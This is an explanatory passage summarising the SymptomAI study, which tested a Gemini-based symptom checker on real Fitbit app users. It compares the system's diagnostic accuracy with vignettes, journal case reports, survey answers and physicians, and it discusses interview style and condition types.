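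In all these records, a clinician asked the questions and chose the words. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that people used without a clinician. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States described their real symptoms to the system, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked questions and offered a list of possible causes.

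The researchers used diagnoses reported by the participants as the correct answers. The app asked participants after the conversation, and again two weeks later if necessary, what a doctor or other professional had diagnosed. The researchers removed very short conversations, those that a language model judged impossible to assess, and unusable reports. This left 1,228 participants, about one in eleven. Some may have misremembered or misunderstood their diagnosis, and some diagnoses may have been wrong.

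The researchers also tested the same model on two sets of written cases and on a survey of the general population.

| Test | Cases | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes written to test symptom checkers | 50 | 91.5% |
| Case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 301 | 81.6% |
| Survey answers | 1,509 | 77.7% |
| Conversations in the app | 1,228 | 72.6% |

The model's accuracy was 19 points lower on its own patients than on the vignettes. The margin of error for 50 vignettes is about 8 points, so the drop is real, though its size is uncertain. One passage of the paper swaps the survey and app figures, but two of its tables agree with the order given here. The true app figure may be a little lower, because Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers and tended to accept matches that clinicians rejected.

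A vignette's writer knows which details matter, but a patient may not, so the app conversations can lack useful information even though they average 748 words and the vignettes 78. One participant typed "Fatigue", then "Headache", and then that the fatigue had lasted about a year. A professional had diagnosed the participant with Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid, but almost nothing in the conversation pointed to it.

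The drop can be far larger. Breda and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which language models listed the right condition in their top three for 94.9% of vignettes they read directly, but for 34.5% when members of the public read the vignettes and passed on the details in conversation.

The system was more accurate when it asked more questions. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five versions of it. In one, the participant led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four interviewed the participant before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and all four were significantly more accurate than the first. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions that doctors learn to ask and 72.1% when the model chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance.

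Three family physicians helped judge 517 of the conversations. For each conversation, two of them each listed five diagnoses from the transcript, and the third marked their lists and the system's without knowing who had written which. When a physician's list was compared with the system's and only one contained the reported diagnosis, it was the system's about 2.6 times as often. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they had to work from the system's questions and could not ask their own.

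The paper also reports accuracy by type of illness, so respiratory and skin conditions can be compared within one test. The figures are top-5 accuracy, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Reported diagnosis | App conversations | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 71.2% (153) | 83.7% (258) |
| Skin and allergic | 72.3% (65) | 88.9% (45) |
| All conditions | 72.6% (1,228) | 77.7% (1,509) |

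In the app, the model did about equally well on respiratory and skin conditions, although it saw no pictures of skin. The way the researchers collected the information made a bigger difference. For respiratory conditions, accuracy was 12 points higher in the survey than in the app, which is too much to be chance. The survey participants already had a diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which may have helped them remember the relevant ones. They also answered a fixed set of questions.

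A stronger model might not close the accuracy gap between patients and vignettes. When Breda and colleagues gave the transcripts to later Gemini models, accuracy improved only slightly. But those models had to work with the questions Gemini 2.0 Flash had asked, and might have asked better ones themselves.

The study provides little evidence about rare diseases. Even a disease at the European threshold for rarity, 1 in 2,000 people, would affect fewer than one person on average in a random group of 1,228.
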